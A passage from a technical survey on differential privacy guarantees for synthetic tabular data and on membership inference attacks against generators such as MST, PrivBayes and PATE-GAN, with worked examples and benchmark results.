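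| ε | μ | Highest advantage, from ε and δ | Highest advantage, from μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε and δ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | 99.996% | 37% |

At ε = 10, the (ε, δ) guarantee alone allows a near-perfect attack, but no such attack exists against Gaussian noise of this size. The leakage is still serious, because an attacker could identify 37% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

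### The case of MST and AIM

The marginal-based generators MST and AIM measure their marginals with Gaussian noise. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) worked out what a privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 means for these generators. A δ this large suits an audit on a dataset of about ten records, but a real release would need a much smaller δ.

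The generators first convert the (ε, δ) budget into *zero-concentrated DP* (zCDP), an accounting system designed for Gaussian noise, with parameter ρ. They choose the largest ρ, and so the least noise, that meets the budget under a standard conversion. If all the noise is Gaussian, ρ converts to Gaussian DP with μ = √(2ρ), which is 0.45 here. The attacker's advantage is then at most 2Φ(0.225) − 1, or about 0.18. The (ε, δ) formula gives a looser bound of (e − 1 + 0.02)/(e + 1), or about 0.47.

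An evaluator who knew only the pair (1, 0.01) would expect attacks up to two and a half times as strong as the noise permits. An audit that measures a μ close to 0.45 is therefore strong evidence that the privacy analysis is tight, even though the attack's advantage is well below the 0.47 that the pair allows. Setting the noise through zCDP also reduces accuracy somewhat. Gaussian noise with μ of about 0.53 would already satisfy (1, 0.01), so the generators add roughly 18% more noise than the budget requires.

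The limit of 0.18 on the attacker's advantage applies when the whole budget goes to measuring marginals. Ganev and colleagues tested the generators this way, with the marginals chosen in advance. In normal use, MST and AIM also spend budget on choosing marginals, by a method that does not add Gaussian noise, so ρ can no longer be converted to μ. The zCDP guarantee still holds and caps the average logarithm of the ratio between the two output probabilities at ρ, here about 0.10. By Pinsker's inequality, the advantage against the complete generators is then at most √(ρ/2), about 0.23, which is also far below 0.47.

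### Which number to publish

Gomez and colleagues argue that machine learning papers should report μ instead of ε at a fixed δ. Their main example is an image classifier trained with noised gradients at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. If only those two values are known, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% could catch over 99.9% of members. The classifier's trade-off curve, which μ = 1.57 matches almost perfectly, shows that such an attack could catch at most 61%.

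They also object that ε values computed at different δ are not comparable. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the first is more private despite its larger ε. Such mismatches are common because papers usually set δ according to dataset size.

The procedure uses accounting software to compute the full trade-off curve, then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve bounds it. The resulting μ errs on the side of overstating the risk. A second number measures how badly the Gaussian curve fits. If this number is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's highest advantage by at most two percentage points.

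μ is a poor summary for other kinds of noise. If all that is known about an algorithm is that it satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0, the smallest safe μ is 1.23. The Gaussian curve would then allow a TPR of 14% at an FPR of 1%, five times the true limit of 2.7%. An algorithm known only by one (ε, δ) pair may have no μ at all. One that publishes the raw data with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but whenever it fails, the attacker is certain. Gaussian DP rules out such failures, and an (ε, δ) pair does not.

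Regulators and data holders are used to ε, so they need a way to convert it to μ. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends μ ≈ ε/5 as a conservative conversion from ε with δ = 0, or ε/3 where rare events can be ignored. This conversion is much stricter than one based on the advantage because it matches the two guarantees at low false positive rates (FPRs), where Gaussian noise protects least. At μ = 1, an attacker can flag members 9 times as often as non-members at an FPR of 1%, and 55 times as often at an FPR of 0.001%. At μ = 0.5, the advantage is at most 0.20, but an attacker who flags only 1% of members can still be right in 81% of accusations if members and non-members are equally common.

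Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, keep the familiar ε scale. They take the highest TPR that the original guarantee allows at a chosen FPR and report the ε that would allow the same TPR with δ = 0. For the MST example with μ = 0.45, this ε is about 1.1 at an FPR of 1% and 0.7 at an FPR of 10%.

The main case in Terada and colleagues' paper is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the data used to draw electoral districts, and critics took this as a sign of weak protection. The paper calculates equivalent ε values from the underlying zCDP guarantee and gets 4.25, 2.94 and 3.18 at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. These are much lower than 19.61, so the critics overstated how weak the formal guarantee is, but they were right that it is weak. An attacker could still catch up to about 70%,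 95% and 96% of members at those FPRs.

For synthetic data, it would be most informative to report the whole curve, or at least the noise and privacy accounting needed to compute it. If there is room for only one number, μ works well for generators that use Gaussian noise, and ε with δ = 0 works better for those that use Laplace noise.

### Base rates

The accuracy figures so far assume a fair coin decides whether a candidate is a member, but real candidates are often much less likely to be members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an epidemic, where the members might be the patients admitted to one hospital and the non-members everyone else in the city. An attacker who calls everyone a non-member would be right almost every time, so high accuracy is little evidence that an attack works. A more useful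 measure is the probability that someone the attacker calls a member really is one.

Bayes' rule gives it. Before seeing the release, the attacker believes that Alice is a member with probability p, which corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). A release in the set S multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, and with δ = 0 that ratio is at most e^ε. The attacker's belief afterwards is therefore at most

1/(1 + e^−ε(1 − p)/p).

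Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, prove this for datasets in which each record is included independently, with its own probability. At a prior of 50% the limit equals the highest accuracy in the first table. A prior of 1% changes the picture:

| ε | Highest belief from a prior of 50% | Highest belief from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
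| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A low base rate makes confident accusations difficult at moderate privacy budgets, but no longer helps by ε = 10. Even at ε = 2, the release can raise the attacker's belief that someone was in the training data from 1% to 6.9%. An insurer might well charge an applicant more after a nearly sevenfold increase in the chance that they were a cancer patient.

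When δ is above 0, differential privacy sets no fixed limit on how certain the attacker can become. Thudi and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight, trained with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If the attacker accuses only when the weight is extremely low, the probability that the accusation is correct approaches 100%, but such releases are rare. In the registry's count with a standard deviation of 9.7, the odds shift toward Alice being in the registry by a factor of more than e^0.5 only if the published number is 89 or higher, which happens about once in a million releases. An attack that flags a reasonable share of members faces nearly the same limit as when δ is 0, because δ only changes e^−ε in the formula to e^−ε(1 − δ/TPR), which matters only when the TPR is close to δ or below it.

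Thudi and colleagues propose that a data holder with more records than it needs could train on a random sample, so that even an attacker who knows the full register would start from a low prior probability of membership. They tested this on two standard image datasets with LiRA, a strong attack based on shadow models, and found that the sampling rate affected the attack's precision more than ε did. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since random accusations also become less precise when members are rare. For synthetic data, a smaller sample also gives the generator less to learn from. The defence hides only whether Alice was in the sample, so it helps less if being on the register is itself the secret.

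### Several records for one person

The derivation compares datasets that differ in one record. If Alice has five hospital visits in the data, with one row each, the attacker wants to know whether all five rows are there, so the DP inequality has to be applied once for each row. Removing each row changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all five changes it by a factor of at most e^(5ε). This is called *group privacy*.

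If Alice has five records in the training data, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record protects her only at the level of ε = 5. The attacker's maximum advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.99, and the maximum accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely rises from 73% to 99.3%. The maximum true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to 99.3%. δ also grows, because changing the records one at a time multiplies the accumulated δ by e^ε at each step and then adds another δ. After five steps the total is δ(1 + e + e² + e³ + e⁴), or about 86δ.

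The bound is tighter with Gaussian noise. Five rows can shift the noisy statistics by at most five times as much as one row, so μ is at most five times as large. A Gaussian mechanism that just meets ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 has μ = 0.27 for one row and 1.35 for five, which limits the advantage to 0.50 instead of 0.99.

The same calculation applies to a household of five if its members join or leave the data together, as they do when one person fills in a census form for everyone. It also applies to a family on a register of a hereditary disease, if knowing that one member is included tells the attacker that the others are too. The calculation uses the number of rows that depend on the fact the attacker wants to learn, even if nothing in the data links those rows.

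A data holder can protect people who have several rows by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all the rows of one person or household. It then has to cap the number of rows each can have and add enough noise to cover that many. To guarantee ε = 1 for people with up to five rows, it would run a generator designed for single rows at ε = 0.2, which takes about five times as much noise. The guarantees a patient gets from two releases with the same ε can differ this much, so any report should state the unit of protection next to ε.

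### When records depend on each other

Humphries and colleagues argue that the usual games understate the danger because they draw members and non-members from the same population. The limit of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) holds in two of the three games they compare. The first uses a fixed pair of neighbouring datasets. The second, which they call the IID game, is a version of the average-case game in which the attacker receives either a random training record or a fresh draw from the same distribution.

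The differential privacy bound on attack success fails in the mixture model game, where the data come from several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals in a city. The experimenter secretly picks one hospital, trains a model on its patients only, and flips a coin. If it lands heads, the attacker receives the record of one of those patients, and if it lands tails, the record of a patient from a different hospital.

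Humphries and colleagues ran this game with standard attacks on neural network classifiers, some trained with DP. In one experiment they used a clustering algorithm to split American census records into two dissimilar groups, then took 10,000 members from one and 10,000 non-members from the other. The attacks had a nearly perfect advantage at ε = 1 and above, far beyond the limit. Less artificial splits, such as by hospital or by school, also raised the advantage compared with shuffled data, though only modestly in a large set of Texas hospital records.

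Suppose one hospital serves only people north of the river and another only people south of it, with 1,000 patients each. The experimenter picks one of the two and publishes the number of its patients who live in the north, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The true count is either 1,000 or 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 14, so the attacker can tell which hospital was picked. Alice, who lives in the north, is a member if it was the northern hospital and a non-member if it was the southern one. The attacker therefore wins every round, for an advantage of 1 against a limit of 0.05.

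Differential privacy still holds here. Removing Alice's record from the northern hospital's data changes the count from 1,000 to 999, and the noise hides that difference. Without her record, the attacker would label her a member just as confidently, along with everyone else in the north, including people who have never been to a hospital. None of the game's non-members come from the north, so these false positives don't lower the attacker's measured success. If the non-members also came from the north, the limit on the attacker's success would apply again.

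Alice's two cases now differ in all 1,000 records instead of one. If she is a member, every record comes from the northern hospital, and if she is not, every record comes from the southern one. Group privacy then gives a factor of e^(1000ε), which puts no useful limit on the attacker's success. Humphries and colleagues make the same calculation and say that the result is not a flaw in DP. Erlingsson and colleagues had made a similar point a year earlier, using training images that all start with a black pixel and test images that all start with a white one. An attacker can separate the two sets perfectly, however private the model is.

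Humphries and colleagues varied the share of men in the training data while keeping the non-members evenly split. When the training data contained only women, an attack on a model trained at ε = 0.01 did about as well as it did on a model trained on balanced data without differential privacy. When the training data was mostly men, the attack's advantage could be negative, meaning it did worse than guessing. The attack labels people as members if the model predicts their income well, and women's incomes in this dataset were easier to predict, even for a model trained only on men. This difference between the populations helped the attack when the members were women and hurt it when they were mostly men.

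A smaller anomaly appeared in their test on 920 heart patients from four hospitals, where the advantage slightly exceeded the limit even after shuffling. They attribute this to drawing members and non-members without replacement, so that no record could be both. In a small pool, this means the two groups aren't independent, so the conditions of the IID game don't quite hold.

The limit requires that Alice's membership be decided independently of everything else in the dataset, but the records can be related. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) defines membership by selection from a fixed parent dataset, whose records may depend on each other in any way. Thudi and colleagues similarly note that their limit holds for data from an unknown source if the data holder then samples from it independently. For example, even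 if the data includes Alice's sister, who shares half her genome, the limit on inferring Alice's membership still holds as long as each sister's inclusion is decided independently.

Real datasets often break that condition, because people enter them in groups. How much this matters depends on what the attacker already knows. A hospital that publishes synthetic data usually says whose patients they are, so the release can't give away the hospital's identity. If the source is sensitive, as when the data comes from one unnamed clinic, the data holder has to protect it by other means, because a per-record privacy budget large enough to keep the data useful won't hide it.

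### Facts about the whole population

The same reasoning explains why learning a general fact is not a breach of differential privacy, even if it harms someone. Suppose a synthetic table shows that smokers in a town get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes raises her premium as a result. The release harmed Alice, but leaving out her record would not have protected her, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion without it.

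Differential privacy compares a release with the one that would exist without a given person's record, rather than with no release at all. A guarantee based on the second comparison would make the data useless, since the reason for publishing health data is to learn things such as how smoking relates to cancer. Whether insurers should be allowed to use such findings is a legal question.

Protection weakens gradually as a group grows, so there is no sharp line between a population fact and a private one. In the registry's count at ε = 1, the informed attacker's advantage was 0.39 for one person. It is 0.78 for three people who are either all in or all out, and 0.99 for ten. The noise barely affects a link between smoking and cancer that rests on thousands of people, which is desirable. But it also does little to hide the presence of ten relatives who share a rare mutation, which they may reasonably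 consider private.

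## Attacks that use only the released table

The privacy budget limits the success of every attack, but an attacker still has to find one that works. To do so with only the published table, the attacker computes a score for each target that tends to be higher for members than for non-members.

### Distance to the closest synthetic record

The simplest score looks for signs that the generator memorized its training records. The attacker measures the distance from Alice's record x to every row s of the synthetic table S and keeps the smallest:

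score(x) = −min d(x, s), over all s in S.

The minus sign makes a close match count as a high score.

An attack that uses only the distance from a person's record to the nearest synthetic record can mistake ordinary people for members and miss unusual members. A married office worker of 35 will have a close match in the synthetic table whether or not her record was in the training data, while a 97-year-old beekeeper will probably have none even if his was. A variant corrects for this by flagging a person as a member only if the nearest synthetic record is closer to theirs than the nearest record in a reference sample.

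Papers on new generators often use a related statistic as evidence of privacy, the proportion of synthetic rows that lie closer to the training records than to a reference sample. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, Ward and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.225) between this proportion and the success of the best attack on each dataset. Distance checks can also miss outright violations of a DP guarantee.

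### Density compared with the population

DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel and colleagues proposed, divides the density of synthetic records around the target by the density of the population there:

score(x) = p_syn(x) / p_ref(x).

A ratio above 1 means that the generator produces records like Alice's more often than they occur in the population. The attacker estimates the denominator from auxiliary data.

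Dividing the synthetic density by the population density also removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the synthetic density of incomes is 0.00002 per euro at €20,000 and 0.000005 per euro at €100,000. An attacker who looks only at this density suspects the person earning €20,000. On a logarithmic scale, each density is multiplied by the income, which gives 0.4 and 0.5, so the attacker suspects the person earning €100,000 instead. If the population densities are 0.00002 and 0.0000025 per euro, the ratios are 1 and 2 on both scales, because changing the scale multiplies the synthetic and population densities at each income by the same factor.

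The attacker can estimate the densities with a neural network or with a kernel method, which places a small bump on every record and adds up the bumps. In van Breugel and colleagues' experiments, the network did better with plenty of data and the kernel method with little. Errors in the population density, which is the ratio's denominator, matter most, because when that density is small, even a small error changes the ratio a lot.

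The main test of DOMIAS used Californian housing records and TVAE, a neural generator without DP. DOMIAS beat earlier release-only attacks, and most of the gain came from dividing by the population density rather than from the better density estimator. The attack grew stronger when the generator trained for longer or on fewer records, and when the data holder published more synthetic rows. With large training sets, the AUC of every attack tested fell to almost 0.5.

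### Shadow models and a classifier

DOMIAS ignores how the generator works. An attacker who can run the same algorithm can instead learn from practice releases. Stadler and colleagues did this in an attack now known as Groundhog, after the title of their paper:

1. Draw many training sets from the auxiliary data and put Alice's record in half of them.
2. Run the generator on each one and sample a synthetic table.
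3. Reduce each table to a list of summary statistics.
4. Train a classifier to tell the lists that come from tables with Alice from the lists that come from tables without her.
5. Apply the classifier to the published table.

Groundhog uses each column's mean, median and variance, a histogram of each column, and the correlations between columns. These statistics describe the whole table, so including one ordinary person barely changes them. Against DP generators, much of Groundhog's success has depended on column ranges that leaked during preprocessing.

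TAPAS, by Houssiau and colleagues, changes the third step. Its attack picks a few columns and counts the synthetic rows that match Alice on all of them, for example the number of nurses in her town who were born in her year. It repeats this for many sets of columns and trains the classifier on the counts. Only counts of rows that match Alice can reveal her directly, so the classifier gets fewer uninformative inputs.

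Both attacks take a lot of computation, because the attacker needs hundreds of complete synthetic tables, and in principle a new set for each target. Golob and colleagues reduced the computation for TAPAS by including each target in a different half of the same shadow datasets. They also used every set of three columns instead of a random choice, which gives 455 counts for a table with 15 columns.

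### MAMA-MIA

MAMA-MIA, the attack by Golob and colleagues described earlier, looks for the target only in the marginals the generator probably measured. To find these marginals, it runs the generator's algorithm 50 times on random samples of the auxiliary data. It stops each run once the algorithm has chosen its marginals, before the slow steps of fitting and sampling. If MST chooses the marginal of age and income in 48 of the 50 runs, it very probably chose it on the real data too.

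The score for a target t is

ζ(t) = Σ w_F · P_syn(F(t)) / P_aux(F(t)),

where the sum runs over the marginals F that appeared in the 50 runs, w_F is the number of runs in which F appeared, and P(F(t)) is the share of records that fall into the same cell of F as the target. Each term is a small DOMIAS ratio, computed on a few columns instead of all of them.

Take two marginals and two targets. MST measured age with income in 48 runs, and occupation with region in 20.

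| Target | Marginal | Weight | Synthetic share | Population share | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Age, income | 48 | 1.20% | 0.80% | 1.5 | 72 |
| Alice | Occupation, region | 20 | 0.45% | 0.50% | 0.9 | 18 |
| Bob | Age, income | 48 | 0.80% | 1.00% | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| Bob | Occupation, region | 20 | 0.65% | 0.50% | 1.3 | 26 |

Alice scores 90 and Bob 64.4. Someone whose cells were as common in the synthetic table as in the population would score 48 + 20 = 68, so the attacker suspects Alice but not Bob. Bob's high ratio on occupation and region has little effect on his score because MST probably never measured that pair.

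Alice's score is still weak evidence. If the generator had 1,000 training records, about 8 would fall into her age and income cell by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and her own record would add 1. The synthetic share of 1.2% corresponds to 12 records, or 4 more than expected. The excess could come from Alice and three other people, four other people, or the noise that MST added. The attacker needs small excesses like this to add up over many marginals. MST measures 14 pairs of columns in a table with 15 columns.

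The method works on other generators with small changes. PrivBayes measures each column given its "parent" columns and allows more parents when the privacy budget is larger, so the attacker must simulate it at the ε the generator used. Private-GSD, the third generator in Golob and colleagues' tests, starts from random synthetic tables and evolves them by mutation and recombination until they match noisy two-column marginals.

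### How well it works

Golob and colleagues tested nine privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1,000, with 30 trials at each. In each trial they drew 1,000 training records from a demographic dataset of 201,279 people, generated 1,000 synthetic records and attacked 32 random people, half of whom were in the training data. The table below shows the average AUC of MAMA-MIA at five of the budgets.

The second column is the highest AUC that the guarantee allows when δ = 0. The two DP inequalities keep the curve of TPR against FPR on or below two straight lines that meet at the point of highest advantage A. The area under these lines is (1 + A)/2, which equals e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

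| ε | Highest AUC allowed | MST | PrivBayes | Private-GSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.502 | 0.516 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.547 | 0.487 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99999 | 0.832 | 0.903 | 0.664 |

At ε = 1 and below, the attack does little or no better than guessing. At ε = 10 it finds a weak signal. Golob and colleagues included ε = 1,000, which nobody would choose for a real release, to see what the attacks can do with almost no noise.

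A further experiment at ε = 10 compared MAMA-MIA, with its 50 shortened runs, to TAPAS with 4,000 shadow datasets, eight times its usual number. Private-GSD ran with slightly different settings in this experiment, so its AUC differs from the one above.

| Generator | MAMA-MIA, AUC | MAMA-MIA, time | TAPAS, AUC | TAPAS, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.614 | 14 minutes | 0.599 | 1.8 days |
| PrivBayes | 0.578 | 11 seconds | 0.565 | 6.4 hours |
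| Private-GSD | 0.612 | 6 minutes | 0.498 | 8.9 days |

The AUC varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an average over 30 trials is uncertain by about 0.02. The differences on MST and PrivBayes are too small to show that MAMA-MIA is the more accurate attack, but it is clearly more accurate on Private-GSD. Its larger advantage is speed, which may also matter legally because the EU's test for anonymous data considers an attack's cost and time. DOMIAS did not do noticeably better than guessing on any of the three generators at this size.

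MAMA-MIA worked about as well when Golob and colleagues removed the training records from the auxiliary data, so it does not rely on the unusually generous assumption that the attacker's data includes them. However, the attacker needs to know which algorithm generated the released table. At ε = 10, versions of the attack built for one generator reached AUCs of 0.504 to 0.546 on another generator's data, compared with 0.578 to 0.614 when the attack matched the generator.

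*TAMIS* (2025) describes a way to infer from the published table which marginals MST measured, without simulating the algorithm. The attacker scores every pair of columns in the synthetic data the way MST would, but without noise, and links the columns into the tree with the strongest total association. This works because MST builds its synthetic data from the pairs it measured, so those pairs tend to stay the most strongly related. Choosing the marginals by hand may therefore not blunt the attack, even though simulations of the default algorithm would not reveal the choice. Finding the tree takes no auxiliary data and less computation than one shadow run, but the attacker still has to know that the generator was MST.

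### Larger datasets

At ε = 10, Golob and colleagues varied the training data from 100 to 31,623 records, and all the attacks tended to weaken as the data grew. The synthetic data became more accurate over the same range, so poor quality cannot be the reason. A simpler explanation may be that one record is harder to distinguish from sampling variation in a larger dataset. With 10,000 training records, Alice's age and income cell would contain about 80 people on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9. Adding Alice changes the count by 1, which is about a ninth of the standard deviation, compared with about a third for 1,000 records.

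PrivBayes was an exception, as MAMA-MIA did almost as well against it with 10,000 records as with 1,000. Golob and colleagues suspect this is because PrivBayes can measure a column together with up to four parents. Few people share the same values in five columns, so each person makes up a noticeable part of a cell even in a large dataset.

### The SNAKE contest

Golob and colleagues developed the MAMA-MIA attack for SNAKE, a 2023 contest in attacking differentially private synthetic data. The organizers gave contestants the full population table and synthetic data from generators trained on 10,000 of its records. The targets were 100 households of at least five people, and each household was either entirely in the training data or entirely absent. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team scored each household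 member separately and then combined the results.

The contest rescaled the advantage so that 0.5 meant random guessing and 1 meant a perfect attack, and it gave more weight to confident guesses. MAMA-MIA came first at every privacy budget for MST and PrivBayes.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, MAMA-MIA | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MST, second place | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
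| PrivBayes, MAMA-MIA | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| PrivBayes, second place | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The scores are higher than in the experiments on individuals because a household contributes five or more records to the data. By group privacy, ε = 10 per record amounts to ε = 50 for a household of five, so the score of 0.79 does not measure a single person's exposure at ε = 10. It does show that a household can be far more exposed than the experiments on individuals suggest.

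The contest also included PATE-GAN, where no team did significantly better than guessing. This may be due to poor synthetic data as much as to the privacy protection. Golob and colleagues cite a replication study in which researchers could not get high-quality data from existing PATE-GAN code, and a table that reflects little of the real data gives an attacker little evidence of who was in it.

### What the gap at ε = 10 means

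At ε = 10, the best of these attacks on individuals reached an AUC of 0.614, while the guarantee allows up to 0.99995. Part of this gap comes from describing the noise by ε alone. A Gaussian mechanism that just meets ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 has μ = 2.00. The score of a random member minus the score of a random non-member then follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2, so the AUC is at most Φ(μ/√2), or about 0.92. This is the better bound for a generator like MST, and 0.614 is still far below it.

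The attacks may be weak. On the same releases of the Californian housing data at ε = 10, TAPAS had an AUC of 0.494 against MST, while MAMA-MIA had 0.650. A data holder who had run only TAPAS would have found no leakage. Golob and colleagues attribute TAPAS's failure to the table having only nine columns, which allow 84 counts of three columns each, compared with 455 for a table of 15 columns. A better attack may likewise find leakage that MAMA-MIA misses. Even at ε = 1,000, where MST adds little noise, MAMA-MIA ranks a random non-member above a random member 17% of the time.

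The guarantee may also be stronger than is needed to stop these attackers, who know only the population and see 1,000 sampled rows. It holds even against an all-knowing attacker with access to the model, and even for the most exposed person in the worst possible dataset. The experiments used random people in ordinary data.

Both explanations predict a low AUC, so the experiments cannot distinguish between them. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the leakage, and the differential privacy proof gives an upper bound. More attacks that use only the released table can raise the lower bound, but their failure would not reduce the upper bound.

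### No single attack wins everywhere

A data holder should run several attacks if some find leaks that others miss. Ward and colleagues' *Synth-MIA* collects 13 that need no knowledge of the generator. They ran these attacks on nine generators and 48 datasets, with five random starts of each generator. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC most often, but in only 25.4% of cases. It estimates how much more likely the synthetic table is under a density fitted to a reference sample when the attacker adds the target to that sample.

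*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 57 datasets, for a total of 2,565 combinations of generator, dataset and random start. The best single attack came first in only 16.2% of them. On data from one generator, pairs of attacks often disagreed on 20% to 40% of the records, which suggests they pick up different kinds of leakage.

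They then combined eight attacks by averaging the scores or by majority vote. The combinations rarely came first but seldom did badly. The average rank on AUC was 3.7 for the best combinations and 5.5 for the best single attack, out of 11 methods. Distance to the closest record was mediocre on its own but contributed the most to the combinations because its errors differed from those of the other attacks. One of the three combinations weighted attacks by their success in the same benchmark, which inflates its results, but plain majority voting did almost as well.

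These comparisons provide little evidence about differential privacy because PATE-GAN was the only DP generator in either. In *Synth-MIA*, the strongest attack on each dataset had an average AUC of 0.536 against PATE-GAN at ε = 1, and between 0.538 and 0.594 against the eight generators without DP. These attacks are too weak to show much difference between generators with and without DP.

Ward and colleagues nevertheless warn that DP can fail. On the ten datasets where attacks on PATE-GAN did best, they identified 19% of members at ε = 1 with no false positives. If accurate, that figure would mean the generator violated its guarantee, because an attack with no false positives on a true ε = 1 generator can identify at most a share δ of the members. The figure is probably inflated. It comes from the best of at least ten attacks on the ten most vulnerable of 48 datasets, and finding no errors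 among at most 1,000 non-members does not prove an error rate of zero. The experiment also used the same members and non-members for all five random starts, so chance differences between the two groups did not average out. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attacks identified 29.8% of members, with a standard deviation of 13 points, against a limit of 27%. A bug in the PATE-GAN code could also produce such results, but the benchmark results aren't enough to distinguish a bug from selection.

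The choice of attack also affects which generators look most vulnerable. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) compared six generators and found that data from a Bayesian network was the most vulnerable in most cases. Attacks also fail when they don't suit the generator. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes a contest devoted to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data step by step. The winning entry, described in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), needed a new method because attacks designed for image diffusion models were ineffective on tables. According to *Finding Connections*, current attacks also fail to exploit the links between tables in a synthetic database. Language models that generate tables give attackers another route, because they write each row as a string of text before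 software converts it into columns. *When Tables Leak* (2025) notes that attacks on the finished columns miss whatever the strings reveal.

### Do private GANs resist better than private diffusion models?

Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* that GANs leak less than diffusion models at the same privacy budget. They trained both with noised gradients on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and trained 20 shadow models to attack each. The table gives the attack's AUC and, in brackets, the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality where lower means closer to real images. The adaptive GAN adjusts how often its discriminator trains.

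| ε | GAN, fixed schedule | GAN, adaptive schedule | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 (5.1) | not tested | 0.75 (3.1) |
| 10 | 0.53 (39.7) | 0.51 (18.6) | 0.60 (14.1) |
| 5 | 0.50 (101.8) | 0.49 (34.1) | 0.55 (30.2) |
| 1 | 0.49 (183.2) | 0.48 (73.2) | 0.52 (72.9) |

The fixed-schedule GAN is a poor comparison because its images are much worse, and a model that learns less about its training data also leaks less about it. The adaptive GAN is a fairer comparison because its images at ε = 5 are nearly as good as the diffusion model's. At that ε, the attack AUC is 0.49 for the adaptive GAN and 0.55 for the diffusion model. At ε = 1, both attacks perform close to random guessing.

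However, the two attacks differ. Against the GAN, the attacker feeds a candidate image to the discriminator and reads its raw output. Against the diffusion model, the attacker measures how well the model removes noise from the candidate and applies LiRA, a strong statistical test. The gap could come from the models or from the quality of the attacks. Both attacks also need more than the released data, because someone who downloads a synthetic dataset can't query the discriminator or the denoising network, though Sebag and colleagues call the attacks black-box.

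Their theoretical argument bounds the attacker's advantage by 2QLβ, where β limits how much the loss on any example can change when one training record is removed, L measures how closely the attack score follows the loss, and Q limits how tightly the scores cluster. Diffusion models get a larger β because their training gives great weight to images with little noise added and usually takes more steps. But a higher upper bound does not imply more leakage, since the true advantage can lie far below either model's bound. The bound also doesn't depend on the scale of the DP noise, so by the same reasoning we would expect a gap without DP too. In the experiment, the two AUCs without DP were 0.74 and 0.75, although the attack on the diffusion model was more accurate, at 79% against 74%.

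For tables, the closest evidence comes from *Synth-MIA*, which tested generators without DP. The strongest release-only attacks had an average AUC of 0.544 against CT-GAN, a GAN for tables, and 0.548 against the diffusion model Tab-DDPM. A newer diffusion model, TabSyn, leaked more, at 0.569, but usually produced better data. Data holders have no good reason yet to expect a private GAN to protect people better than a private diffusion model that produces tables of equal quality.

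## Why unusual records stay more exposed

Most of the attacks so far used randomly chosen targets, so the results describe the average person's risk. An average AUC of 0.55 could mean that the attack does slightly better than guessing on everyone, or that it identifies one person in ten perfectly (an AUC of 1) and only guesses about the other nine. Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on the attacker's success for every record, but the leakage below that limit can differ greatly between people.

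### How an unusual record stands out

Suppose a generator trained on 1,000 records counts the people in each combination of age and occupation. Alice, a 35-year-old office worker, shares her combination with about 8 others, and that number varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2.8. A 97-year-old beekeeper is the only person in his combination in about 99 datasets out of 100. Each of them adds exactly 1 to a count, but the variation in the number of other 35-year-old office workers helps to hide Alice, whereas only the noise added for differential privacy hides the beekeeper.

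The table gives the highest advantage of an attacker who sees the noisy count for the target's cell and knows the population but not the other records.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Ceiling for everyone | Alice | Beekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

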